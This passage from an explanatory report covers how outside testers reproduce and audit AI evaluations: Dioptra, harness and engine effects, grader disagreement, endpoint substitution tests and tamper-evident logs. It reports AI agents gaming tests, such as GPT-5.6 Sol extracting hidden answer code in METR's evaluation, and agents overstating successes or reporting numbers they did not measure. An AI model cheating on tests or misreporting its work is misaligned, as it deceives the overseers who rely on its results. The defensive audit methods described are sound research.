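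4. The tester creates an experiment, which is a container for related runs, and attaches the entrypoint to it.
5. The tester submits a job, which is a single run with the settings filled in. Here they are a strength of 3%, 100 rounds of search and the daytime pictures.

The job then joins a queue. A worker, a software container with the necessary packages installed, takes the job and runs it. Dioptra comes with two workers, for the machine-learning packages TensorFlow and PyTorch, and users can build others. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the platform can run on a laptop or across several machines. The company would probably want several machines, with workers on computers that have graphics processors, because 100 rounds of search on 1,000 pictures takes a lot of computation.

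The job takes the classifier as an artifact, Dioptra's term for a stored output of an earlier job. If the company trained the classifier in Dioptra, the training job has already saved it, and the tester only has to select it. If the company trained it elsewhere, somebody has to import it first. Because every artifact must belong to a job, the simplest way is to run a short job that loads the file and saves it as an artifact. A user can also attach a file to an existing job, but NIST's *Artifacts* warns that later jobs can't use such a file unless the user specifies the code for reading it.

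Before a run, Dioptra checks that the parts of the test are compatible. NIST's *Entrypoints* gives the example of a task that requires a table of data but receives a line of text, which Dioptra flags as a mismatch. This could save the tester from finding the error after a night's computing. The check wouldn't catch a wrong number of the right type. If the tester types 0.3 instead of 0.03, the attack will change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, and the classifier will look very weak.

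When the job finishes, the tester reads the metric on the job's page or downloads it. A metric has a name, a value and a step number, so the tester can follow a quantity through a run. Suppose the tester records accuracy after every 25 rounds of attack A and gets 78%, 73%, 71% and 70%. The curve has nearly flattened, so more rounds would probably not change the result much. If accuracy had instead dropped from 76% to 70% over the last 25 rounds, it would still have been falling when the budget ran out, and the company should extend the search before relying on the 70%. NIST's *Metrics* also describes how to collect the final figures from every job in an experiment, which would give the company a table of all 48.

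The table would still lack the robust accuracy against several attacks together, which depends on which pictures each attack fooled the model on. The entrypoint should therefore save the result for every picture as an artifact. Otherwise, the tester may have to run the jobs again.

### How a second user repeats the job

Suppose an auditor with an account on the company's installation wants to check the 70% figure for attack A. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines a snapshot as a specific version of a resource, such as a plugin, entrypoint, experiment or artifact, at a point in time. If the company rewrote its attack code in June, the auditor can still find the code that ran in March. The stored classifier also remains readable, because Dioptra ties it to the plugin version that saved it.

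The auditor can retrieve most of what a rerun needs. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* contains commands for reading a job's snapshots, settings, input artifacts, metrics and log. It has no single command for repeating a job, so the auditor has to assemble the rerun from these parts:

1. Look up the March job and note its settings, including the strength and the number of rounds.
2. Identify the artifact that held the classifier, and check that it is the version in the company's claim.
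3. Compare the March snapshots of the plugin and the entrypoint with the current versions, and restore the old ones if they differ.
4. Submit a new job with the same settings and the same classifier to the same kind of worker.
5. Compare the new metric with the old one, and read both logs if they disagree.

The auditor may well prefer to do this on a separate installation that the company doesn't control. NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* includes guides to importing resources and distributing plugins, so the auditor can move the code there. The auditor would also need the classifier and the pictures.

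The snapshots may omit things that affect the result. They don't describe a worker's installed packages or the computer it runs on, and the pictures may be in an ordinary folder that someone has since tidied up. The auditor should therefore ask the company for a copy of the worker and a list of the files.

Rerunning the company's test, even perfectly, only checks whether its result can be reproduced. If the company chose a weak attack or photographed all its signs in June sunshine, the auditor will get the same flattering result. Dioptra doesn't solve this directly, but once the auditor has the company's entrypoint working, they can fairly easily substitute a stronger attack or pictures taken in November. That would be a better use of the auditor's time than repeating the original test again.

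### Shared permissions

An auditor and a developer who share an installation of Dioptra need access controls to keep some things from each other. NIST described these controls as "coming soon" when it released version 1.0.0 in 2024, and the project page for version 1.1.0 uses the same phrase.

By May 2026, NIST had not finished the permission system planned for its test platform. NIST's *Groups* describes a system in which each member of a group would have separate permissions to read, change and share resources. Until it is finished, every user belongs to a single public group with full permissions, so anyone with an account can see and change everybody else's work. Accounts require a password, which lets a company keep strangers out, and NIST's *Users and Groups* says that they also allow the platform to attribute actions to people.

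This is awkward for a purchaser who wants to withhold test cases from the supplier, because the supplier could open them, though it matters little to a research group whose members trust each other. A hospital that invited two rival software companies onto one installation would be showing each company the other's model. A user can also delete a job, add a metric to it or supply a metric's timestamp, which affects whether an outsider can trust the stored history.

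The practical solution is to give each party its own installation and exchange only the files that both agree to share. This loses much of the convenience of a shared platform, and the auditor, rather than the software, must track where each copy of the classifier came from.

### Hosted language models

Dioptra suits models that the tester can download. According to Digital Watch's *NIST unveils AI model risk test tool*, at its 2024 release it worked only with such models, for example Meta's Llama family, and not with models like OpenAI's GPT-4 that customers reach over the internet. It had this limit because NIST had built it for attacks on image classifiers. The example experiments in the version 1.1.0 documentation involve vision and audio models.

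The restriction is probably not absolute, because Dioptra runs whatever Python code the user registers. A hospital's programmer could write a task that sends questions to a hosted model and saves the answers. The hospital would then have a record of its own side of the test, but not a copy of the model. The developer could change the model the next day, and a rerun might give different answers for reasons that the hospital's snapshots could not reveal. The hospital would also have to write or import everything specific to language models, such as code to run attacks, handle long conversations and grade replies. garak, PyRIT and Inspect already include these, so a purchaser of a hosted chatbot would do better to start with one of them and consider Dioptra only if it needs to manage many experiments.

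The purchaser should read the contract before using any of these tools. JD Supra's *AI Testing*, a legal commentary on Dioptra's release, advises users to check that their licence allows testing software, that the test won't disrupt the service for others, and that it doesn't breach the supplier's acceptable-use policy. These checks matter more for an automated scanner than for a person typing a few hostile questions, because a scanner can send thousands of attacks in an hour, which the supplier may mistake for real abuse.

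### Use in audits

It is hard to tell how much auditors use Dioptra. NIST introduces its list of uses with the words "We envision", so the list only shows intended uses. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that feedback from users had helped to shape the tool, but neither that article nor NIST's announcement names an auditor, agency or company that has used Dioptra to check a developer's claim. The tool is free and anyone can install it without telling NIST, so there could be audits that nobody has publicised.

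Auditors may need other kinds of help more than they need test platforms and attack libraries. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined around 400 auditing tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far less help with the work that comes before and after an evaluation. The gaps included the discovery of harms, which means learning who is being hurt and how before anyone knows what to measure, and advocacy, which means getting somebody to act on the result.

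The hospital's triage assistant shows why the early stage matters. The hospital could use Inspect or Dioptra to measure how often the assistant agrees with its nurses, but not whether the nurses' ratings were right. Checking the ratings would require a tool that collects complaints and traces patients, which would be more like a medical records system than an attack library.

The Harvard count of findings without a public fix suggests a similar gap at the later stage. Faster attack software would help an auditor produce more findings, but it would not help the auditor get a developer to respond to them.

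The interviews predate Petri and much of the current software for testing agents, so the number of tools in each category has changed. But the newer tools are mostly for the evaluation stage, which already had the most tools. This is understandable, since a programmer can write a useful attack library alone, while a system for tracing harm to patients requires hospitals to cooperate.

### Tools made by the developer under audit

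The British government's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri, Anthropic's own testing tool, when it tested the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers are likely to use developers' tools commonly in the future, because developers have the money and engineers to build good testing software, and few outside testers do.

An auditor has sound reasons to use a tool connected to a developer. Petri's code is public, so the institute could read it and change it. If the developer and the auditor get different results from the same software, they can settle the disagreement more easily, by comparing settings and transcripts rather than arguing about whose method is better. An auditor who refused every tool connected to a developer would also have to give up garak and PyRIT, which come from Nvidia and Microsoft, because both companies develop models.

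The main drawback is that the developer has probably already run the tool and fixed many of the failures it finds easily, so a clean result from the auditor adds little.

Shared software also means shared mistakes. Suppose a tool misses 30% of a model's serious flaws. If the auditor uses a different tool that also misses 30%, and the two tools' failures are unrelated, together they will miss only

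$$0.3\times0.3=9\%.$$

If the auditor runs the developer's tool a second time, the figure may stay close to 30%. Real tools' failures are seldom unrelated, because their authors read the same papers, so a second tool helps less than it would if the failures were unrelated. Anthropic's Petri also relies on the institute's Inspect harness, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organizations' results, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

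A developer's tool comes with instructions for the grading model, which reflect the developer's opinion of what counts as bad behaviour. Anthropic might reasonably regard a refusal as safe where a hospital would regard it as a failure. If the grading model also comes from the company under audit, it may overlook faults it shares with the model it is grading. An auditor can address much of this fairly easily by writing new scenarios, rewriting the grading instructions, using another company's model as the grader and having people read a sample of the transcripts. The auditor's report should list these changes, since "we tested the model with Petri" could describe either the developer's own test or a substantially different one.

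## Reproducing a result

A developer and an auditor who run the same tool may get different figures. If the figures match, how strongly this supports the result depends on who repeated the test and how much of the original test they reused.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, distinguishes between repeatable, reproducible and replicable results. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same set-up. It is reproducible if another team gets it using the first team's materials, such as its code and data. It is replicable if another team gets it using its own materials. Until 2020 the ACM used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round, so older reports may use them in the opposite sense.

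Take the sign classifier, with its robust accuracy of 55%. The company repeats the result by running its two attacks again. An auditor reproduces it by running the company's attack code on the company's 1,000 pictures. A second auditor who photographs 1,000 other signs and writes new attacks is trying to replicate it, and should not expect exactly 55%. If this auditor gets 54%, the margin of error on the difference between the two figures is

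$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{1000}+\frac{0.54\times0.46}{1000}}\approx 0.044,$$

or about 4 points, so the two results agree. Both also meet the 50% criterion, which is the conclusion that matters to the company.

Someone deciding whether to rely on an audit needs replication more than reproduction, because reproduction reuses the company's pictures and attacks, along with any flaws in them. But an auditor should usually reproduce the result first. Otherwise, if the replication gives a worse result, nobody can tell whether the classifier is weaker than the company claimed or the two tests measured different things.

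### Seeds and sampling

Many tests involve chance. An attack on a classifier often starts from a random point, and a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed. A tester who records the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, can often repeat an attack on a classifier exactly. Tests of agents are harder to repeat. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation between runs, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays in the software the agent uses.

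In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They gave three coding models the same 500 programming tasks, using two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token. One agent's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

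The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. Two single runs of the same agent can therefore easily differ by

$$1.96\times1.5\times\sqrt{2}\approx4.2\text{ points}$$

by luck alone. If each tester averages ten runs, this falls to about 1.3 points. A report also has to say how it combined the runs. One of the agents solved 34% of the tasks in an average run, 53% at least once in five runs, and only 16% in all five.

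### The software that serves the model

Someone who downloads a model's weights needs an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and generates text from them. Different engines do the same arithmetic in different orders, and computers round after each step. A machine that kept only three digits would get 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it added from the left, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Real engines make much smaller errors, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that token may then be different.

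*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares five engines with a standard reference program, using the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware and a temperature of 0. In the worst case, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. On the same problems, a larger model's scores differed by less than 0.1 points across the engines. The researchers trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to the engines' default settings, which a tester can correct.

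Engines can also affect resilience results. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine. A developer could therefore test a model's safeguards on one engine and deploy the model on another where they are weaker.

A team can't detect the engine's effect on a score by repeating its own test. With each engine, the DeepSeek model got the same mathematics score on all twelve seeds, even though two of the engines gave scores more than 16 points apart. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in use or on offer, and found in an analysis of 35,000 machine-learning publications that researchers rarely report which one they used.

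### Two harnesses, two scores

On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

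With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from runs with different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

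In July, OpenAI had argued for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI naturally prefers settings that make its models look better, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

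ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, mistakenly used scores from different harnesses. That comparison gave Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

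### Graders and scoring rules

Two graders can disagree about the same results. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun published experiments, then asked two AI auditors, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, to check for cheating, such as copying a number instead of measuring it. For one agent, based on Google's Gemini, 869 results matched the expected values. Codex rejected 173 of them and Claude rejected 119, so the agent's success rate was 67.6% by Codex's audit and 72.9% by Claude's.

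Claude also rejected none of the 961 matching results from Opus 5, another Claude model, while Codex rejected 43. Claude was more lenient with Gemini too, so this doesn't prove favouritism. People checked a sample of 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had missed 8 of these and Claude had missed 15.

Testers who agree about what a model did can still score it differently. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves out the 20 tasks it cheated on.

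METR faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

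| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The gap is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a second team that used the same scoring rule but rewrote the instructions might get a different figure.

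### When the model is hosted

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it as well as change it. Once the model is gone, nobody outside the company can rerun a test on it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of its Codex programming models three days' notice that it was withdrawing them, although it later kept them available to approved researchers.

A tester can reduce the problem by choosing a dated version of the model, if the developer offers one, instead of a general name that may refer to a newer model next month. But a version name doesn't specify how the provider serves the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that honest providers choose different temperatures, add their own hidden instructions and usually document neither. Dishonest providers may also answer some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one.

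### Checking which model answers

An auditor can test statistically whether an endpoint, the internet address to which customers send requests, serves the model its provider claims. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. The test can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a substitution.

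Mei and colleagues' test, API-TAIL, is for models whose weights the auditor can download. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests to the endpoint and runs a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gives it), $H_t$ is the surprise the local copy would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance.

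Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all 200 scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero. If the model has been substituted, a few answers still look odd after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the model if there are more than legitimate settings would produce. In the researchers' trials, this limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

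Many of the best-known models are available only through their developers. For these, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test the model's memory of obscure facts. KBF works roughly like this:

1. The auditor asks the official endpoint for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that it answers consistently. A consistent wrong answer is useful too, because other models are unlikely to make the same mistake.
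2. The auditor asks the official endpoint the same questions again to see how often it disagrees with itself.
3. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and raises an alarm if it disagrees significantly more often than that.

The auditor had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and the official endpoint changed its answer on 4.3% of them. Allowing for uncertainty, the true rate could be about 6.4%, so the test flags an endpoint only if it disagrees on about 8% or more. One reseller's endpoint disagreed on 19.7%.

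| | API-TAIL | KBF |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | The claimed model's weights | A trusted endpoint for the claimed model |
| Queries per audit | 200 requests | 105 to 681 short questions in the original 16-model trial |
| Cost per audit | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, plus the cost of preparing questions |
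| False alarms | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints | None in 16 trials |
| Complete substitution | Not the main target | Caught all 155 |
| Partial substitution | With 10% of answers replaced, caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Caught it 95% of the time once the share replaced reached 15% to 55%, depending on the models, using two rounds of questions |

KBF raised no false alarms in 16 trials, but by the calculation used for attacks that never succeed, that rules out only rates above about 17%. Fang and colleagues later ran another 28 trials without a false alarm, and the 44 trials together lower the limit to about 7%. API-TAIL almost never detected when long answers came from one deployment of the claimed model's previous release, even when that release supplied a quarter of them.

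The two studies also show how hard it is to avoid both false alarms and missed substitutions. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, temperature and background documents, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test wrongly flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints. After Mei and colleagues recalibrated the same test to tolerate honest variation, it missed every case in which a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers. Both teams were comparing an older test with their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

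In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six resellers, and six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. A flag shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, and Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause needs other evidence. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test on resellers. They warn against treating a pass as proof of faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

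An auditor of resilience should be especially careful with a pass from KBF. Fang and colleagues designed the test to ignore changes in hidden instructions to avoid false alarms, but those instructions may be part of what makes a model refuse a harmful request. Two endpoints could therefore give the same answers about obscure facts and still differ a good deal in how well they resist jailbreaks.

### Agents that rerun published experiments

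Reproducing a result takes so much work that researchers have begun to give the task to AI agents. Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents reproduce results from machine-learning papers, which raise many of the same problems as audit reports.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, began with 1,463 published measurements from 36 papers whose authors had released code. Five people, helped by coding agents, separately tried to reproduce each one. They reproduced 1,029, or 70%. Of the rest, 183 ran but gave a different number, 186 failed because of missing files or faulty code, and 65 needed more computing power or access than the team had.

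The researchers used the five human results to decide how close an agent had to come. If the results have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, an agent's number had to fall within

$$\bar{x}\pm\max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right).$$

For example, if five people measure accuracies of 89.8%, 90.0%, 90.2%, 90.4% and 90.6%, an agent's result must fall between about 89.2% and 91.2%. A score of 95% would fail, because the aim is to reproduce the result, not improve on it. The agent must also pass an audit of its logs. One agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported a projection of 206 seconds instead.

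Four agents tried to reproduce all 1,029 measurements, first with the authors' released code and then with improved materials. For the improved version, an AI agent had repaired the code, written instructions for installing the right software, added a script to launch each experiment and written a guide explaining the choices. The average success rate rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. The weakest agent gained 23 points and the strongest gained 5.5, so good materials partly made up for a less capable agent.

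Some of the repairs fixed serious faults. One paper's code had silently given all 10,000 validation images the same label. Another paper left out how to combine four distances, and an agent added them and reported 60 where the paper had 15. The prepared guide included the instruction to average them. In a smaller trial with one agent, removing any one of the four parts lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points. Preparing the materials cost about $140 per paper, and it would take at least eight reruns of all the papers to recover that through lower running costs.

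In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by including papers whose authors had released very little. They took 100 papers from a 2025 conference and fixed the result to reproduce, the tolerance and the computing budget in advance. Four agents tried each paper once. Another AI model graded the runs from logs and saved files rather than the agents' reports, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders'.

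| What the papers' authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents stopped early. The most common mistake was to rewrite the paper's method without checking any part of it against the published numbers. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73.

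The two studies' success rates are not comparable. Wang and colleagues tested agents only on measurements that people had already reproduced, and used several stronger models. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the leading closed models because of cost, and had no human reruns to show whether the agent or the paper caused a failure. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence on the value of good materials because they gave agents the same papers with and without the extra preparation. In the RECLAIM comparison, papers without code may also have been harder for other reasons.

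Neither study provides much evidence about hosted models. Wang and colleagues dropped four papers because those papers required access to closed models, and Salunkhe and colleagues excluded any paper that required a paid service.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tried running the same tests together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024, began with a joint exercise by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when summarising a text, and on how well it handled several languages. A second exercise in 2025 tested two models in ten languages and compared the judgments of AI graders with those of people who spoke the languages. A third, in July 2025, tested agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud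 and cybersecurity.

The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test consistently, not to rank the models, so the exercises are better evidence about methods than about any model's resilience. They also relied heavily on models with downloadable weights, which let each institute run the same model on its own computers. Agreement between institutes would be harder to interpret for a hosted model, because its developer might have changed it between tests.

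### What a report must state

Wang and colleagues required a record of each human rerun that included the starting code, any edits, the software and hardware, the settings and seeds, the raw outputs, and how the final score was derived from them. This is a good minimum for an outside test, but a report on a language model also needs details of the model, harness and grader. Platforms such as Dioptra can save some of this automatically.

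| The report should state | For a downloaded model | For a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the test | The tester can keep a copy | The tester has only a name, and the version may disappear |
| Inference engine, numerical precision and hardware | The tester knows them | The developer often doesn't disclose them |
| Hidden instructions and filters | The tester sets them | The developer often keeps them secret |
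| Temperature and other sampling settings | The tester sets them | The tester can request them, but some endpoints ignore the request |
| Harness, prompts and what the model can remember | The tester can publish them | The tester can publish them, but may not see the model's saved reasoning |
| Test cases, seeds, and numbers of runs and attempts | The tester has them | The tester has them, though a seed may have no effect |
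| Grader, its instructions, and rules for cheating, refusals and crashes | The tester has them | The tester has them |
| The output and score for every case | The tester has them | The tester has them, but a contract may forbid publication |

Testers have reasons to withhold some test items. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private so that developers can't train models on them, and a red team may not want to publish prompts that still work. Another trusted tester can then check the result privately.

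A result is harder to reproduce when the test depended on access that only the developer can grant. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version with some safeguards removed and access to the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers don't get. Another team couldn't rerun the whole evaluation without OpenAI's help. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

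If the tester has saved the model's outputs, other people can check the grading even when nobody can rerun the model. Salunkhe and colleagues published their agents' transcripts for this purpose because a new run would not produce the same ones. A reader who thinks the grader was too lenient can regrade the transcripts, but this can't show how the model would have answered a question the tester never asked.

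## What a provenance record proves

Anyone who regrades a saved transcript assumes that it shows what the model wrote. The transcript is part of the test's provenance record, which sets out which model, data, code and settings produced a result, and in what order. An auditor who receives this record needs to find out whether it is complete enough to rerun the test, whether it has changed since it was written, and whether it was true when it was written.

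A provenance record can be complete and unaltered but still false. Suppose the company with the sign classifier measures a robust accuracy of 55% and writes down 65%. Its record names the model version, the pictures, the attacks and the seeds, so another tester could repeat the run, and a hash shows that nobody has changed the record since March. Snapshots, such as those that Dioptra keeps, help with completeness, and a seal (a hash, hash chain or signature) shows that a record hasn't changed, but neither shows that the record was true.

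In this case a rerun would expose the false figure. But nobody can rerun a hosted model after its developer has withdrawn it, and an agent may behave differently on each run, so an auditor often must rely on the record alone.

### What a matching hash shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

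Suppose the company hashes three files in March and an auditor hashes them again in October. In between, somebody has changed one character in the configuration, so that the strength of the attack is 0.01 instead of 0.03. The hashes might begin like this:

| File | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Pictures | c41e | c41e |
| Configuration | 2b90 | e85d |

The mismatch shows that the configuration differs by at least one byte from the file the company hashed in March. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone who changed the file, which version the test used, or whether the change matters. An extra space at the end would also have changed the hash. Here the change matters a good deal, because an attack that can alter each pixel by only 1% is much weaker, but the auditor has to compare the two versions to find that out.

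The auditor can conclude from the two matches that the model and the pictures are the same files as in March, since the chance of a different file having the same hash is negligible. The matches don't show that the company ran the test on those files, or that the test produced the figure in the report.

Hashes are also worth little if the company holds the only copy, because it could edit a file, hash it again and replace the old hash. The auditor should therefore take a copy in March, or the company could have an outside service timestamp the hashes. For a log with many entries, a hash chain makes this easier. If $e_t$ is entry number $t$ and $H$ is the hash function, the chain is

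$$c_t=H(c_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t),$$

where the bars mean that the two pieces are joined together. Changing the third entry changes $c_3$ and every value after it, so the auditor needs to keep only the latest value. The chain says nothing about whether the third entry was true in the first place.

### The Hearsay study

This is a particular problem with AI agents, because the harness usually also writes the only record of a run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no such record, and the other three had only a log that the same software writes.

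A language model did this reading and had to cite the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit to the remaining one. No person checked these particular verdicts, although anyone can look up the cited lines.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had altered the records after aider wrote them.

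Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, it omitted tool calls from the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing in those records showed that they were misleading. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

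Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Three language models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
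| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the clean records. The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered one, so a less skilled forger would be caught more often than these figures suggest.

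Missing replies were harder still to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones, so it trusted the false records more often than the honest ones. Both models did much better on invented sentences. Claude caught all 14, and DeepSeek caught 11.

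The same models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each overestimated the share of its citations that rested on something besides the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get a summary that accurately describes a false record and overstates the evidence for it.

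What worked was a second log that the harness could not write to:

1. A separate program records every request that the harness sends to the model and every reply that comes back. It also records every process that starts and every file that changes.
2. The program links its entries in a hash chain, and an outside service timestamps the latest one.
3. After the run, a script compares the two accounts. Anything in the outside log but not in the harness's record is an omission. Anything in the record but not in the log is an invention or a rewrite.

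For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers fixed all the rules before any records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It correctly reported missing items in 15 of the 84, where SWE-agent had left gaps. The calculation used for attacks that never succeed shows that zero false alarms in 84 records rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.5%.

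The results depend heavily on those rules. On an earlier set of records, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had listed in advance. After they extended the list, it flagged only one clean record. The exemptions may well need similar adjustment for a new record format before an auditor can rely on the result.

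Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to get invented content past the comparison. It never succeeded with newly written text, but it succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line fix stopped this, and all 50 of the model's attempts in the next round failed.

The logged messages can show that a model reported passing its tests, but they can't prove that the tests passed, so the log also covers processes. In another test, the researchers made a harness change failed tests to passes before the output reached the model or the record. The log also held each process's exit code, which indicates whether the process succeeded, and these codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

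Other gaps are harder to close. The harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the log holds only the success code of the process that produced it. Someone could alter the rest of that output unnoticed. The study also covered only five harnesses, a single operator, and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each.

The most important assumption is that whoever runs the outside log is honest. The researchers checked their log against the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched. A hospital that tests a rented model could do the same, since the provider is a separate company. When a laboratory tests its own model in its own harness, it controls the record, the log and the provider's copy, so someone else needs to hold one of them.

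### Signed models and bills of materials

A log of the test doesn't tell a purchaser whether the model it has received is the one that somebody tested. For models that people download, a signature can help. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signatures, which works like this:

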